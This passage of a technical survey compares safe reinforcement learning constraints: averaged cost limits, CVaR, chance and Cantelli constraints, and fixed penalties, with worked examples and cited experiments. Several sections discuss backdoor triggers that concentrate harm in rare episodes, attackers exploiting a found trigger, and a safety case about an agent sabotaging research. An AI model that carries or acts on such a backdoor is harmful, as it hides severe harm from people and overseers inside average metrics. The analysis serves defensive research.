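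Pandit and colleagues also use a positive part, but they take the average first and penalise max(E[C] − d, 0). For the two-prompt model and a limit of zero, that penalty is max(−2.5, 0), or zero, so it does nothing to correct the unsafe response. They state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a limit on every possible response would make training brittle by focusing it on the single worst violation. Their cost model scores responses between 0 and 1, so negative costs cannot offset harm, but harm can still be diluted because any limit above zero allows a few responses with scores near 1 among many with low scores.

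### Violations that cancel during training

A similar offset can occur between policies over the course of training. In theoretical work on constrained Markov decision processes, a common measure of how far an algorithm exceeds its cost limit d while learning is the sum of J_k − d over all training episodes, where J_k is the expected cost of the policy used in episode k. An episode well below the limit can therefore cancel one above it. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) say they do not consider such behaviour safe in practice.

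If an algorithm alternates between a policy with an expected cost of zero and one with an expected cost of 2d, where d is the limit, the positive and negative violations cancel, even though half the episodes used a policy at twice the limit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes the same point about earlier Lagrangian methods, which could be fully unsafe in half of the episodes and still meet their guarantee. The algorithm it proposes ensures that the share of training episodes whose policy exceeds the limit by any fixed margin shrinks towards zero as training continues.

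The remedy is again to add up only the positive parts, max(J_k − d, 0), so that episodes below the limit cannot cancel those above it. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this sum the "hard" violation and notes that it is never smaller than the version that allows cancelling. When a robot learns on the job, cancelling can hide real accidents. The distinction can also matter for a model trained in advance, because a Lagrangian guarantee may cover only the average of the policies that training passed through. Pandit and colleagues observe that nobody can obtain that average policy by averaging a large model's parameters. The developer instead releases one of the individual policies, which may come from an unsafe phase of training.

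J_k is itself still an average over starting states and random outcomes, so none of this work prevents dilution.

### Rare and hard situations in a large average

Researchers raised this objection about dilution before anyone applied it to language models. Ma and Guan (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, argued that a constraint on the expectation over starting states allows any particular starting state to be unsafe. They trained a second network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so that cost from a dangerous start would be weighted heavily even if that start was uncommon. Some states are unsafe whatever the policy does, such as when a car is already too close to a wall to stop. No multiplier can enforce the limit in those states, so the method aims for the safest policy available. The trained multipliers also indicate which states are unavoidably unsafe.

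Hounie and colleagues give another reason to expect violations to concentrate in rare situations, even when they bring no extra reward. Whether a model meets a requirement on a prompt depends on the prompt's difficulty and on how many similar prompts the training data contain. Models learn to meet the requirement least well on rare and difficult prompts, and an average constraint does not require improvement on those prompts once easy ones have brought the average within the limit.

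Per-prompt limits would sometimes be impossible to meet, so the method lets each prompt exceed its limit by an amount u and penalises the average of u². An excess of 10 on 1% of prompts has the same mean as an excess of 0.1 on every prompt, but its penalty is 100 times as large. In fine-tuning tasks on safety, tool use and search ranking with small language models, the method reduced the largest violations while largely preserving performance.

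Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), working in robotics, argued in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that expected cumulative cost treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They were concerned with safety while a system explores during training. In their example, an agent tries to approach the centre of a forbidden circle, and each step inside costs 1. Two paths have similar total costs, but one stays inside for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They regarded the long stay as more harmful and less useful for learning where the boundary lies.

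The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) measure is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, as a fraction of the episode's length. It averages the highest fraction from each batch of training episodes. A stricter version averages only the worst batches. On the hardest circle task, two algorithms had the same average cost per training step, 0.11, but differed greatly in how their unsafe steps were grouped. In the last third of training, one had an EMCC of 0.20 and the other 0.50.

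EMCC measures severity only by how long a violation lasts, so a single disastrous step counts as a short run. EMCC can also make a bad policy look safe. On three of the circle tasks, one algorithm learned to cut straight through the forbidden area and had among the lowest EMCC values late in training, although its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. They proposed it as a way to compare algorithms and left its use as a training objective to future work.

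### The same 5% limit, averaged or applied to each scenario

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) tested dilution more directly, using a military simulator to compare results when the limit stays fixed and only what it applies to changes. Their introductory example is a planner who faces two equally common situations, A and B. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 in both and breaks a rule 10% of the time in B but never in A. Standing down earns 0.3 and breaks no rules. A risky plan earns 1.0 but breaks a rule 60% of the time.

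If violations may average 5% over the two situations, the best policy uses the cautious plan in both. All its violations then fall in B, where the rate is 10%. If the 5% limit applies to the plan chosen in each situation, the planner must stand down in B, and the average reward drops from 0.80 to 0.55. The average constraint therefore allows a higher average reward, but it exposes whoever flies in B to more risk.

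In the experiments, a policy chose a complete plan for a simulated air strike from 8,640 possibilities, including standing down. A mission counted as a violation, with a cost of 1, if it lost too many crewed aircraft, left one with too little fuel or sent one into closed airspace. Otherwise its cost was 0. The missions were divided equally among five scenarios. Bagci and colleagues compared seven learning methods, each with 8,000 training missions and three random seeds, and tested every trained policy on 200 new missions per scenario. Four methods limited the average violation rate to 5%. Another, HardNet-PPO, aimed for a rate of 5% in every scenario.

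Two policies trained under the average constraint met it overall but far exceeded 5% in one scenario. One was trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which searches at each update for a better policy with an acceptable predicted cost. The other was trained with PPO-Lagrangian and a filter against planned routes through closed airspace. The table shows the violation rates of their recommended plans and those of the HardNet-PPO policy with the highest rate in any single scenario. It also marks the scenarios where a policy declined to attack.

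| Scenario | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian with filter | HardNet-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salt Pan | 17.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Basin Ridge | 0%, no attack | 19.5% | 0%, no attack |
| Narrow Sea | 0%, no attack | 0%, no attack | 0%, no attack |
| North Fell | 0%, no attack | 0% | 0% |
| Long Reach | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| All five | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

With five equally common scenarios, a 5% average violation rate permits up to 25% in one scenario if the others have none. Both policies came close to that maximum, and each had all of its violations in a single scenario.

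The scenario with the violations was not always the hardest one. A fixed rule of thumb produced no violations in 200 Salt Pan missions, while CPO broke the rules in 34. CPO avoided violations in other scenarios largely by standing down, and the unused allowance from those scenarios offset its violations in Salt Pan. Basin Ridge looks more like a hard scenario, since most of the constrained policies stood down there and the same rule of thumb lost aircraft in 194 of 200 missions.

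Neither policy gained reward from its violations. In both scenarios, other methods found plans that earned more reward and broke fewer rules. The violations were failures of learning that the average constraint did not correct, not a use of its slack to gain reward. Bagci and colleagues say that the average-constraint methods had not converged within 8,000 missions, and the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian was still rising when training stopped. Longer training might have removed these violations, but the average constraint did not require it, since both policies already met the constraint.

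Such concentration was possible but not typical in the recommended plans. The four methods with average constraints produced 12 policies, and their recommended plans stayed within 5% in 56 of 60 combinations of policy and scenario. The results were worse when Bagci and colleagues drew plans at random from each policy's full range, which is the behaviour the average constraint governs. Seven of the 12 policies met the 5% average under this random sampling, but four of those seven exceeded 5% in at least one scenario.

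HardNet-PPO stayed within 5% in every scenario on both tests. This result cannot be attributed to the per-scenario limit alone, because the method also trains a model of risk, blocks plans that the model rates as too dangerous, and checks the ratings against further missions. HardNet-PPO also stood down in most runs of Basin Ridge, even though a high-reward plan with no violations in testing existed there. During training, each violation stopped it from trying uncertain plans in that scenario for about 20 missions, so it often stopped searching before it found the safe plan. Its average reward was still about the same as that of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian (0.574 versus 0.581).

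### Concentration that nobody arranged

In all these experiments, the harm became concentrated through optimisation, exploration or the difficulty of particular cases, without an adversary or a planted trigger. The situations were also far more common than the triggers that make the argument most alarming. Nearly half of Alpaca-7B's responses were unsafe in the experiment on compensation, and each air mission scenario made up a fifth of the training data. The evidence therefore supports the two mechanisms at moderate frequencies, but the claim that they permit very large costs at one episode in a thousand rests only on algebra.

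The mission costs were also either 0 or 1, so that study could detect more frequent violations in one scenario but not more severe violations. An opponent who could steer every mission into Basin Ridge would still have raised the PPO-Lagrangian policy's violation rate from 3.9% to 19.5% without modifying the policy.

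## The case that an average constraint is enough when cost measures harm correctly

The two delivery robots, one that scrapes a wall on every trip and one that knocks somebody down on one trip in a thousand, do the same harm in total. Somebody who only wants to keep total harm low has no reason to prefer one to the other. Defenders of average constraints accept that the triggered cost can reach d/p, but they point out that only a share p of episodes contain the trigger. Over N episodes, the expected harm in triggered episodes is therefore at most

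pN × d/p = dN,

however rare the trigger is.

A limit on concentration can lead to more harm. Suppose a developer limits CVaR to 10, with α at 1%. A robot that does harm of 5 on every trip meets the limit. A robot that does harm of 1,000 on one trip in a thousand, and none on the rest, fails because its worst 1% of trips average 100. The developer would have to choose the first robot, which does five times as much harm on average.

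Defenders of the average constraint argue that if knocking somebody down is worse than a thousand scraped walls, its cost should be higher than 1,000. If the right cost is 1,000,000, the robot averages 1,000 per trip, and a limit of 1 on average cost excludes it. In their view, a disagreement about how bad an injury is should be settled in the cost function.

This defence assumes that cost is proportional to harm and that the average covers the same mix of episodes as deployment. It also concerns the expected total harm, which can differ from the actual total when harm is concentrated in a few episodes. Over 1,000 trips, the second robot knocks down one person on average, but there is a 37% chance that it knocks down nobody and a 26% chance of two or more accidents. The total is much more predictable over a million trips, with an average of about 1,000 accidents and a standard deviation of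 32.

### When no single decision matters much

It matters less that harm is concentrated in rare episodes if no single episode can do much damage. In *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when no handful of decisions can matter much and the only concern is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

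In the formal version, a system makes T decisions (T is a number, not the trigger). If the system behaves as intended afterwards, no single decision can change the expected value of the outcome by more than ρ. Training on a decision takes effect k decisions later. Christiano aims for a total loss of at most a constant times ρk√T, compared with a system that always behaves as intended. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the maximum loss over a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.01 per decision.

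Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex training losses. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them. The argument also depends on correctly measuring how good each decision is.

Under these assumptions, a rare trigger does limited damage. Each triggered decision has a cost of at most ρ, and if the trigger becomes more common, the developer retrains the system on the new episodes. Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting as a subproblem to solve before tackling catastrophes. He did not claim that the real world is low-stakes, and he warned that many small decisions can add up to great harm if people cannot understand what the system is doing.

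Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.) The agent works in a datacentre that has no outside connection and is reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours. The developer trains the agent to make mistakes in at most a share ε of its actions, and keeps training it during deployment so that the error rate does not drift. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining mistake is as harmful as possible. They argue that even then, sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions, more than the agent could take in one run at that error rate.

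An average error rate establishes this last step only with a further assumption. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1% and Z is 50. Runs then average 10 bad actions. If mistakes are independent, the chance of 50 or more in one run is less than one in a trillion. But if a trigger concentrates them, one run in five can contain 50 bad actions while the other four contain none, and the error rate is still 1%. The argument therefore requires the error rate to hold within each run, or some other reason to believe that mistakes do not cluster.

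### Choosing a cost that expresses another aim

An expected-cost constraint can often control something other than total harm if the cost is changed. Let the new cost be 1 if C exceeds b and 0 otherwise. Its average is P(C > b), so limiting this average to ε gives the chance constraint, and limiting it to zero gives the almost-sure constraint. A per-context constraint requires one expected-cost constraint for each context, with a cost that counts only in that context.

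CVaR also fits this scheme. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the excess max(C − ν, 0) as the cost. If its average is at most δ, the definition of CVaR gives

CVaR_α(C) ≤ ν + δ/α.

The bound is tightest when ν equals the quantile from that definition, which nobody knows before training, so Tabas and colleagues trained once with ν set to zero and estimated the quantile from the result. Their guarantees apply to the cost of individual states, weighted towards the start of a run, and not to the total cost of an episode. They tested the method on two simulated agents whose destinations lay outside the safe region. Penalising the excess brought the bound on CVaR to its target, while penalising the original cost produced an overly cautious policy that earned less reward.

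*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the approach to a humanoid robot and a small drone. The aim is for at most a share δ of episodes to contain any unsafe step. In an episode of H steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/H and each safe step costs −δ/H, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero therefore keeps the average number of unsafe steps at or below δ, which is the limit described earlier and achieves the aim. The negative costs of safe steps can offset very little harm, because they add up to only −δ even in a completely safe episode.

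The result is exact without discounting. In the experiments, training worked better with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which multiplies the cost of a step by γ once for every step that came before it. Unsafe steps late in an episode then count for less, so the constraint guarantees only that the share of unsafe episodes is at most δ + e, where the error term e satisfies

e ≤ δ(H − 1)(1 − γ) / (2γ^(H−1)).

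The humanoid makes 50 decisions a second for 10 seconds, so H is 500. With γ at 0.999, the exact error is about 0.3δ, so a target of 1% becomes a guarantee of 1.3%. With γ at 0.99, the error is about 29δ and the guarantee weakens to 30%. Replacing δ/H with a smaller number removes the error but makes the constraint more conservative.

Giving each episode a single cost based on whether it contained a violation would have been simpler, but this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. The experiments therefore used the step-by-step cost, smoothed so that the robot also benefits from staying away from the edge of the safe region. On a squatting task, the policy was safer than one trained with PPO-Lagrangian and earned a very similar reward. The physical drone avoided obstacles while staying inside its arena. The experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the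 theory, but the policies were safer than the guarantees required.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives theoretical bounds suggesting that constraining the probability of a violation achieves a better trade-off between safety and reward than constraining a cumulative cost. Defenders of expected-cost constraints can accept this result, because the probability of a violation is the average of a cost that is 1 in episodes with a violation and 0 in all others.

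### Making large costs count for more

A cost of 0 or 1 takes no account of how far an episode exceeds the limit. A convex cost, such as C², does the opposite and counts large harms more than proportionally. (Finance has a counterpart in limits on expected utility with a concave utility function.) Suppose the constraint limits the average of C² to D. Triggered episodes can account for at most all of that average, so p E[C² | T] ≤ D. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, which gives

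E[C | T] ≤ √(D/p).

Making the trigger 100 times rarer therefore raises the bound only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for an ordinary expected-cost constraint. The table compares the highest cost each constraint allows in triggered episodes, with limits set so that a policy that costs 10 in every episode exactly meets each one. The limits are 10 on the average of C, 10 on CVaR with α at 1%, 100 on the average of C² and 10,000 on the average of C⁴.

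| Trigger probability p | Average of C | CVaR | Average of C² | Average of C⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 316 | 56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 316 |

For triggers rarer than one in 10,000, the squared cost gives a tighter bound than CVaR. Raising the cost to a higher power brings the bound closer to that of an almost-sure constraint, but makes the average harder to estimate because a few extreme episodes account for most of it.

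Squaring the cost drops the assumption that only total harm matters. An episode with a cost of 20 and one with a cost of 0 together count twice as much as two episodes with a cost of 10 each, although the total cost is the same. Squaring makes sense only if the developer thinks concentrated harm is worse than the same harm spread out.

### What a finite penalty deters

A developer can subtract a fixed penalty M from the reward each time a violation occurs, instead of limiting the average cost. Whether a given M deters rare violations depends on where the gain from them arises.

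Suppose a delivery robot can see the marked floor, and gains G by driving carelessly there and nowhere else. If the marking appears on a fraction p of trips and each violation carries a penalty M, careless driving at the marking changes the robot's average reward by p(G − M). This change is negative whenever M exceeds G, so any penalty above G deters the violation, even if the marking appears on one trip in a million. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves a related result for tasks with many steps, where an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a penalty at every later step. If each action has a predictable outcome and a safe way to continue is always available, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy take only safe actions.

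A fixed penalty per unit of cost can therefore deter harm that an average constraint allows. In the earlier example, careless driving brought 2 units of reward per unit of cost at the marking and 1 unit in the corridor. Under the average constraint, the multiplier λ would settle between 1 and 2, so careless driving at the marking would still gain more reward than it lost to the penalty. A fixed penalty above 2 would deter careless driving in both places.

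Now suppose the robot cannot see the marking, and saves time by driving fast on every trip. Its gain comes from all the trips that end without an accident. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents while they run, gives a minimal example of this kind. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it causes a violation and incurs the penalty M. The risky action has the higher average reward if

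(1 − p)G − pM > 0, or equivalently p < G/(G + M).

To deter the violation, the penalty M must be greater than G(1 − p)/p. If G is 1, M must exceed 999 when p is 1/1000, and 999,999 when p is one in a million. Whatever finite penalty the developer picks, a sufficiently rare violation will still be worth the risk.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive a penalty that makes optimal policies minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and find a similar dependence. To get the penalty, they multiply the range of the reward per step by the longest expected time to the end of an episode, then divide by the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. For a single decision like Besanson's, that difference is p, so the formula gives G/p.

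Penalties of this size make training harder. In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties lengthened training, while smaller ones led to less safe policies. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty weights can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too conservative. In the robot experiments, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty weight did about as well as the new method on the squatting task, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks. Raising the penalties for the drone made training unstable. For methods that also reward a policy for keeping its actions random, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough finite penalty can bring the policy as close to full safety as the developer wants, though not all the way.

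Besanson concludes that finite penalties cannot in general replace hard constraints. The example is weaker evidence against average constraints, because Besanson's own remedy is an average constraint that assigns a cost of 1 to each violation and limits the average cost to zero. The example also doesn't refute the argument from total harm. If M is the true harm of a violation, measured in the same units as reward, the robot takes the risk only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. A rule against every action that might cause an accident would keep delivery robots from moving at all. Besanson answers that the cost of breaking a regulation cannot be measured in the same units as operational reward, in which case M has no correct value.

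### Where the conditions fail

The argument from total harm works only if costs are proportional to harm, and costs learned from human comparisons may not be. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which many developers use to train reward and cost models, the share of people who prefer one response to another determines the difference between their scores. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair differ only in an obvious spelling error, while one answer in the second gives dangerously wrong medical advice. If nearly everybody prefers the better answer in both pairs, the model assigns the same score difference to each. Learned scores can also fall below zero, which lets harmless answers offset harmful ones in the average.

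Pandit and colleagues score responses from 0 to 1. This rules out negative scores, but it also caps high ones, so two responses can both score 1 even if one does a thousand times as much harm as the other.

Finer scales help up to a point. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, uses a model to grade responses on four levels that combine the severity and likelihood of harm, though the top level has no upper limit. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) shows what a yes-or-no measure can miss. In its tests of AI agents that use tools, a filter cut the measured attack success rate to zero, but 2% of episodes reached the fourth level of a severity scale by another route. Developers may have no scale at all for the gravest harms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case did not formally define severe harm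 or classify harms by type or likelihood. The reviewers would expect a medical safety case to name specific patient outcomes and an automotive one to use a scale of injuries.

Of the three adversaries, only the trained system exploits a faulty cost model. Optimisation favours harmful behaviour that the model scores too low, because this behaviour earns reward while using up less of the cost limit than it should. The average cost can then stay within the limit while the average harm rises.

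Irreversible harm is a different problem because developers cannot correct it by retraining. Daniel Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, said in AXRP's interview *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022) that a very intelligent system with any influence on the world could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a small number of actions. In Christiano's bound, ρ would then be comparable to everything at stake, so the bound would guarantee nothing useful. If each episode independently has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a million episodes is 63%. Buhl and colleagues say their argument works only in low-stakes settings, which probably excludes the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope human judges make fewer errors when more is at stake, so that only minor mistakes survive training. An attacker can make the surviving mistakes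 serious by planting a backdoor whose trigger appears only when a single action would do irreparable damage.

The average also has to reflect how often triggers occur in use, and both kinds of attacker can prevent this. A planted trigger may never appear in testing, and an attacker who finds a trigger after deployment can use it as often as they like. Retraining during deployment can limit the damage from either attacker if someone recognises the harm and the system survives long enough to be retrained. If retraining takes effect after 100 episodes, an attacker who shows the second robot its marking in each one causes harm of 100,000, as much as the robot would normally cause in 100,000 trips.

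## The case for constraining the tail in reinforcement learning

Harm can be concentrated in a few episodes even when nobody attacks the system. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal near a hazardous area. Each step inside the hazard added 1 to the episode's cost, and the limit on average cost was 15 per episode. An agent trained under this limit with a Lagrange multiplier averaged 14.3 over 300 test runs, so it met the constraint. The worst tenth of those runs averaged 141.8 and accounted for about 99% of the total cost. An agent trained with no constraint had a higher average, 21.7, but its worst tenth averaged 56.5.

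Under the average constraint, the mean was therefore lower but the tail was much worse. The constrained agent also earned less reward, with an average return of 0.27 against 0.97 for the unconstrained agent, so reward did not compensate for the bad runs. The 300 runs came from three training runs with 100 tests each, so a single badly trained policy may have produced most of the worst 30. Whether or not it did, the result would have satisfied the average constraint.

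Advocates of tail constraints conclude that the limit should apply to the bad episodes themselves, restricting how many episodes go badly or how bad the worst ones are. They do not require every episode to be safe, which may be impossible when the environment is random.

### From portfolios to episodes

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outage probability" for the probability of a failure, such as a car accident or a packet lost in a telecommunication network. A chance constraint limits this probability directly, but it is awkward to optimise because an episode that nearly failed looks the same as one with zero cost. The data therefore provide little guidance until failures occur.

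CVaR avoids this difficulty, though at first it seems harder to calculate. To average the worst 1% of outcomes, one apparently has to find the quantile where the worst 1% begins, and that quantile moves whenever the policy changes. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios with a technique that calculates VaR and minimises CVaR at the same time. The technique rests on the formula that defined CVaR earlier, the minimum over ν of

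F(ν) = ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α.

When ν rises by a small amount, the first term rises by the same amount and the second falls by that amount times P(C > ν)/α. So F falls as long as more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost above ν, and rises once fewer do. An optimiser that lowers F therefore finds the quantile, so nobody has to supply it.

For example, suppose ten episodes have costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 30, with an average of 5, and let α be 20%. The worst two episodes have an average cost of 18.5. The table shows F for several values of ν.

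| ν | Average excess over ν | Average excess divided by 0.2 | F(ν) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |

F is flat between 4 and 7 because exactly two episodes have costs above any value in that range. If the worst episode's cost had been 300 instead of 30, the 80% quantile would still be 4, but CVaR would be 153.5.

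With α at 25%, the tail contains two and a half episodes. The formula still works and gives 15.6, counting the 30 and the 7 in full and the 4 at half weight. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, describe CVaR generally as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. Here VaR is 4 and has a weight of 20%, while the losses beyond it average 18.5 and have a weight of 80%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers finite samples of this kind and shows that linear programming makes many large calculations practical.

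The same function explains why CVaR can stand in for a chance constraint. Take any ν below b. An episode that costs more than b exceeds ν by more than b − ν, so its excess divided by b − ν is greater than 1. For all other episodes this ratio is at least zero. Averaging over episodes gives

P(C > b) ≤ E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (b − ν).

If F(ν) is at or below b, the average excess is at most α(b − ν), so P(C > b) is at most α. A CVaR limit of b therefore guarantees a chance constraint with the same b and with ε = α. The reverse does not hold, since in the ten-episode example only 20% of episodes have a cost above 4, but CVaR is far above 4. Optimisation researchers call a stricter and more tractable condition of this kind a safe approximation, meaning that any policy that meets it also meets the original constraint, though some acceptable policies fail it.

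Krokhmal and colleagues extended the method from minimising CVaR to maximising expected return under a CVaR limit, and used several limits with different tail sizes to shape the whole distribution of losses. Using several limits can also tighten the earlier bound on triggered cost. If the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes is limited to 10, episodes with a trigger that appears once in 10,000 episodes can still cost 1,000 on average. Adding a limit of 50 on the average cost of the worst 0.01% reduces that maximum to 50.

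### Three earlier algorithms

Chow and colleagues, in their work on percentile risk, applied the formula to reinforcement learning by treating ν as one more quantity to train. At each iteration, their algorithm runs the current policy for N episodes and makes three updates. In these updates, L is the limit on CVaR, s is the share of the N episodes that cost at least ν, and x is those episodes' total excess over ν, divided by N.

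1. It moves ν towards the quantile, raising it if s is greater than α and lowering it if s is smaller.
2. It changes the policy to improve performance minus the CVaR penalty described earlier, λ/α for each unit of cost above ν.
3. It changes λ in proportion to ν + x/α − L, the estimated CVaR minus its limit.

ν moves fastest and λ slowest, so each quantity has nearly settled before the slower ones change much. Under standard assumptions, Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum. For a chance constraint they drop ν, penalise every episode over the limit by the same amount, and adjust λ from the share of such episodes.

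Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on a buyer who must decide when to purchase. The price doubles or halves at every step, and waiting adds a small cost. The CVaR constraint required the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes to be at most 3. A policy gradient method without a risk constraint had an average cost of 1.18, and its worst 5% averaged 4.46. With the CVaR constraint, the overall average rose to 2.00 and the worst 5% also averaged 2.00. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap between this result and the limit to the algorithm's settling in a local optimum.

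One of their chance-constrained methods also shows the weakness of limiting only how often costs are high. Its 95% quantile was 2.30, within the limit of 3, but its worst 5% averaged 4.01, higher than the 3.33 for the corresponding method with no risk constraint.

The policy update in this approach uses cost information only from episodes in the tail. With N at 1,000 and α at 5%, about 50 episodes determine the penalty. Chow and colleagues could use an N of 500,000 in a small simulated market, but a robot or a large model cannot run that many episodes for each update.

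Yang and colleagues reduced the need for data by assuming a shape for the distribution. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, trains one network to predict the mean of the cost still to come, μ, and another to predict its variance, σ². It treats the cost as Gaussian, so that

CVaR_α = μ + k_α σ,

where k_α depends only on α and is about 1.75 for the worst 10%. Every episode helps to estimate the two moments, and the formula supplies the tail.

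In the robot experiment, the version that constrained the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes reduced that average to 14.3, within the limit of 15. The overall mean cost fell to 1.4, and the average return fell to −0.43. A version set to the worst 90%, which is close to an ordinary average constraint, had a mean cost of 4.2 and a return of 0.56, both better than those of the agent with the average constraint. That agent's very high costs in its worst episodes therefore look like a training failure that the average constraint didn't correct, rather than a tradeoff for higher reward.

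Jung and colleagues tested the same Gaussian method in three environments of increasing difficulty, where a robot sought a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. The cost limit was again 15. An agent with an average constraint kept its mean cost near 15 but exceeded the limit in about 35% of episodes. The Gaussian method aimed to reduce that share to targets of 10% and 20%. It met these targets in the simplest environment but missed them in the other two, even though satisfying a CVaR constraint should in theory guarantee the corresponding chance constraint. Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to the Gaussian assumption, which fixes how fast the probability of a high cost falls.

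They constrained the quantile directly instead. The ordinary policy gradient applies to expected sums of step costs, and a quantile is not an expectation. Jung and colleagues showed that, when each action has a predictable result, one can approximate the quantile by an expected sum after adding a suitable extra cost to each step. To calculate that extra cost they fitted a Weibull curve to the tail,

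P(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^κ),

and let networks learn β and κ for each state, so that the tail could fall off quickly or slowly. The share of episodes over the limit then stayed close to the target in all three environments.

Jung and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method uses almost all of the allowed share of violations, because this earns more reward. It also means that a trained system that gains from violations tends to commit them in about 10% of episodes when 10% is allowed.

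### Canary

At a strict limit, a method that learns from violations has few of them to learn from. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, return to the mean and variance, as Yang and colleagues did, but drop the assumption that costs are Gaussian. Their method, Canary, replaces the chance constraint with a consequence of Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite mean μ and variance σ². For any t above zero,

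P(C − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

Set t to b − μ, the distance from the mean to the limit, and require the right-hand side to be at most ε. Rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint:

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (b − μ)², with μ ≤ b.

Taking square roots gives μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ b. When ε is 2%, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs were Gaussian, a margin of 2.05 standard deviations would satisfy the chance constraint and 2.42 would satisfy the CVaR constraint.

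Cantelli's inequality is the tightest bound possible from the mean and variance alone, because one distribution reaches it exactly. In that distribution, a fraction ε of episodes have cost b and the rest all have the same lower cost, which is the pattern a policy with a trigger produces. Using the Cantelli constraint therefore amounts to assuming the most dangerous cost distribution with the given mean and variance.

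It follows that the three constraints are nested. With the same b, and α equal to ε, every policy that meets the Cantelli constraint meets the CVaR constraint, and every policy that meets the CVaR constraint meets the chance constraint. The Cantelli constraint therefore carries over CVaR's bound on triggered cost, and the variance makes a tighter one possible. If triggered episodes make up a share p and their average cost differs from μ by g, this difference alone contributes g²p/(1 − p) to the variance. So g is at most σ√((1 − p)/p), and combining this with the constraint gives

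E[C | T] ≤ b × max(1, √(ε(1 − p) / ((1 − ε)p))).

With b at 10 and ε at 1%, a trigger present in one episode in 1,000 can cost about 32 on average, compared with 100 under a CVaR limit of 10. A trigger present in one episode in a million can cost about 1,000, compared with 100,000. For very rare triggers, the bound rises as slowly as it did for a squared cost as the trigger gets rarer. The constraint achieves this by being much stricter about ordinary variation in cost as well.

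To train a policy under the constraint, Tangri and Calliess needed to express the square of an episode's cost as a sum over its steps. Without discounting, they charge each step

c² + 2yc,

where c is the step's cost and y is the total so far. Two steps that cost 3 and 4 are charged 9 and 16 + 24, which adds up to 49, the square of 7. The policy also receives y as an input, because the charge for a step now depends on what came before. Canary then follows CPO, one of the methods in the air mission experiments, and keeps each new policy close to the last. If no nearby policy has an acceptable mean, Canary lowers the mean as far as it can. If the mean is acceptable but the Cantelli constraint is out of reach, it reduces that violation, and only when both are attainable does it pursue reward.

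The main argument for Canary concerns noise. Tangri and Calliess compare the variance of each constraint's estimate, and of its gradient, with the square of the true value. For N episodes, this relative variance is proportional to

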